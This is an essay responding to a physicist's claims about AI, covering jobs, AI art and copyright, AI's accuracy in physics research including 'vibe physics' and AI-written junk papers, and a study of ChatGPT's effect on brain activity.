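Collier expects AI to be too inaccurate to replace workers. She also expects some companies to replace them anyway, find that the AI isn't very good, and hire people back as contractors or on lower pay.

The blogger thinks this is roughly right but overconfident. Underwriting has used machine learning for years and still needs a lot of human expertise, though not on each application. The blogger, who found ChatGPT practically useless for coding, guessed that it got about 75% of the way to a finished job. A company's customers who are happy with 75% can use ChatGPT themselves instead of paying the company, and the blogger considers this competition the real threat to jobs. The 75% figure is long out of date, but the point about competition gets stronger as the figure rises.

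Collier's forecast, by contrast, holds only if the AI fails, because otherwise the companies have no reason to hire anyone back. Where the AI is good enough, the workers don't get even the worse contract, so Collier may have been too optimistic on this point.

She also complains that AI art is bad and that people shouldn't have to look at it. The blogger, a hobbyist artist, replies that most free art is bad and that artists owe nothing to people who aren't paying them. This is a reasonable defense of the artists but a weak one of the platforms that decide what people see.

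On copyright, Collier says it would be a problem if someone asked an algorithm for a song in the style of Prince. The blogger answers that human musicians imitate each other constantly, that this is how genres work, and that critics of AI should be wary of strengthening copyright law that already treats musicians badly. The blogger cites a successful lawsuit by Marvin Gaye's heirs against Ed Sheeran, but there was none. A jury cleared Sheeran in May 2023, in a case brought by the heirs of Gaye's co-writer. Gaye's family did win a case against the writers of "Blurred Lines", which would have supported the argument just as well. Neither side had a measurement of how often these systems produce near-copies of their training data, and the blogger asks for a study of this in image generators.

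### Testing the accuracy claim on physics

Physics, Collier's own subject, is a good test of whether AI is too inaccurate to trust. In July 2025 Travis Kalanick, the founder of Uber, told the *All-In* podcast that he had been using ChatGPT and Grok to explore the edge of quantum physics and had come "pretty damn close" to some breakthroughs. He called this "vibe physics", after "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and an AI writes it. Kalanick resembles the people in Collier's videos about crackpots and about billionaires who say they could have done physics. Gizmodo's *All-In Podcast Boys Poke Fun at Uber Founder's AI Psychosis* says that chatbots only remix their training data and can't make new discoveries in quantum physics.

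4gravitons' *Microdosing Vibe Physics* (2025) made a more useful criticism, that vibe physicists had the roles backwards. They supplied the intuition and expected the AI to check it, but chatbots were good at vibes and awful at checking. Chatbots could handle mathematics that fitted into a simple script or resembled a competition problem. For anything else they had to use other software, which the user could have run without them.

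Professional physicists were already seeing the results. Woit, in *Various and Sundry* (2025), expected language models to be much better than ordinary crackpots at writing worthless papers, because the models' papers would be hard to distinguish from much of what physicists already post online. In the comments, an astronomer described a paper, since withdrawn, that cited at least one reference an AI had made up. Kevin Zhou, who works on proposals for new precision experiments, had counted one or two nonsensical papers a day in his part of particle physics.

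Zhou explained that his field is so exposed because it is easy to miss a source of noise or to overestimate the signal an experiment would detect, for instance by forgetting that the apparatus shields itself from the effect. An experimentalist refereeing a paper may not catch an overestimated signal, and a theorist may not catch missing noise. AI lets many more people produce papers that look reasonable but contain one or both mistakes. In the long term, Zhou worries that governments will spend a lot of money on experiments that can't work.

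All of this fit Collier's case in 2025, but the picture in 2026 is very different. In Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI, recalls that GPT-5 took 30 minutes to reproduce one of his best papers, which had taken him a very long time. GPT-5's successors derived new results in theoretical physics and quantum gravity. Even the blog 4gravitons came to accept that good scientific AI systems can consistently do certain kinds of research. Its example is a significant next step in an ongoing programme of theoretical physics, for which someone paid about $1,000. It compares this with the $15 million spent on having AI solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

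These results refute both the general claim that AI isn't accurate and Gizmodo's claim. By one viewer's account, Collier also said in the 2023 video that AI doesn't create anything new, which is no longer true either. The data scientist who blogs at A Trivial Knot was also wrong to expect that ChatGPT would not surpass human experts. But the reason given in *Response to Dr. Collier on AI* has held up well. Machine learning beats experts where it can get large amounts of unambiguous ground truth, as in chess, where anyone can verify a checkmate. Mathematics is more like chess than the blogger supposed, because a computer can check a proof.

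A patient whose skin condition rarely appears in the training photographs gets no such check, and neither does a rejected mortgage applicant. A machine-found theorem doesn't make a dataset less biased or establish who is to blame for a bad decision, so it doesn't affect Collier's 2023 claims about bias and accountability. Her remark about knowing the tools' limitations also holds up. A theoretical physicist with $1,000 to spend can choose a sensible problem and recognise a wrong answer, and Kalanick could do neither reliably. But the limitations changed, so anyone who learned them in 2025 had to learn them again a year later.

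Physicists disagree about where this leads. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit discusses a paper by the physicist Hsu, who used AI for it and now runs an AI business. A commenter was surprised that the main paper mentioned only peripheral help from AI, while Hsu explained the AI's role in a separate paper. Woit doubts that journals will finally learn to separate worthless papers from good ones, and thinks AI is more likely to "finish off the field for good".

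Physics World reported a milder discussion among four experts, who roughly agreed that the human contribution to physics is taste, or asking good questions. One of them, Ginsberg, said that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, unlike the best physicists. But Ginsberg and another panellist, Schwartz, both said AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade. Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, told Quanta Magazine that language models could both help and harm the field (*In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures*, 2026).

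### Two years of ChatGPT

In her 2026 video "this is what 2 years of chatgpt does to your brain", Collier turns from AI's errors to its effects on users. The video is about Marcel Bucher's column in the journal *Nature*, "When two years of academic work vanished with a single click", on losing work kept in ChatGPT. Under the video, *For your consideration* quotes a line calling the column a perfect illustration of how "consistent daily use of chat boxes destroys your brain".

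One man's column can't show that, because nobody measured Bucher's thinking before he started using ChatGPT, and nobody knows how he would have worked without it. People also lost years of work to dead hard drives and stolen laptops long before chatbots, so losing work isn't evidence of a damaged brain. Collier often exaggerates in her titles, as she did in "the sham legacy of Richard Feynman", and this one may be partly a joke. But viewers could easily take it as a medical claim, and a well-known study seems to support it.

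Researchers at the MIT Media Lab released that study in 2025. Chow reported in TIME that they divided 54 people aged 18 to 39 into three groups and had them write essays for the SAT, an American college admission test. One group used ChatGPT, one used Google's search engine and one used neither. Sensors on the scalp recorded electrical activity across 32 regions of the brain. The researchers found that the ChatGPT group had the lowest engagement and did worse on measures of language and behaviour.

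This is better evidence than an anecdote because it compares people doing the same task with and without the tool, but the study is small, with about 18 people in each group if the groups were equal. Less brain activity is also expected when a machine does part of the task, as is presumably the case when someone uses a calculator for long division. It doesn't show whether the person has become worse at the task. Writing essays for a college entrance test is also quite different from two years of a scientist's daily work.

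The researchers expected to be misunderstood. Willison (2025) quotes them answering "No!" to the question of whether language models are making us dumber, and asking people to avoid words such as "brain rot", "harm" and "damage". In Pirate Wires' *ChatGPT Doesn't Cause Brain Damage* (2025), a psychologist who dislikes what careless use of chatbots does to writing still objected to reporters treating an unreviewed draft as proof of injury. The MIT Media Lab added to the misunderstanding by including a piece headed "The evolutionary reason why ChatGPT is dangerous for your brain" among its links on the subject.

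Collier could argue more modestly that people get worse at things they stop practising, and that scientists who hand drafting and planning to a chatbot every day get less practice at both. That would be hard to dispute, but it would take a much longer study to find out how much worse they get and whether the time saved is worth it. Bucher's column supports the narrower advice to keep a copy of your work somewhere other than ChatGPT.
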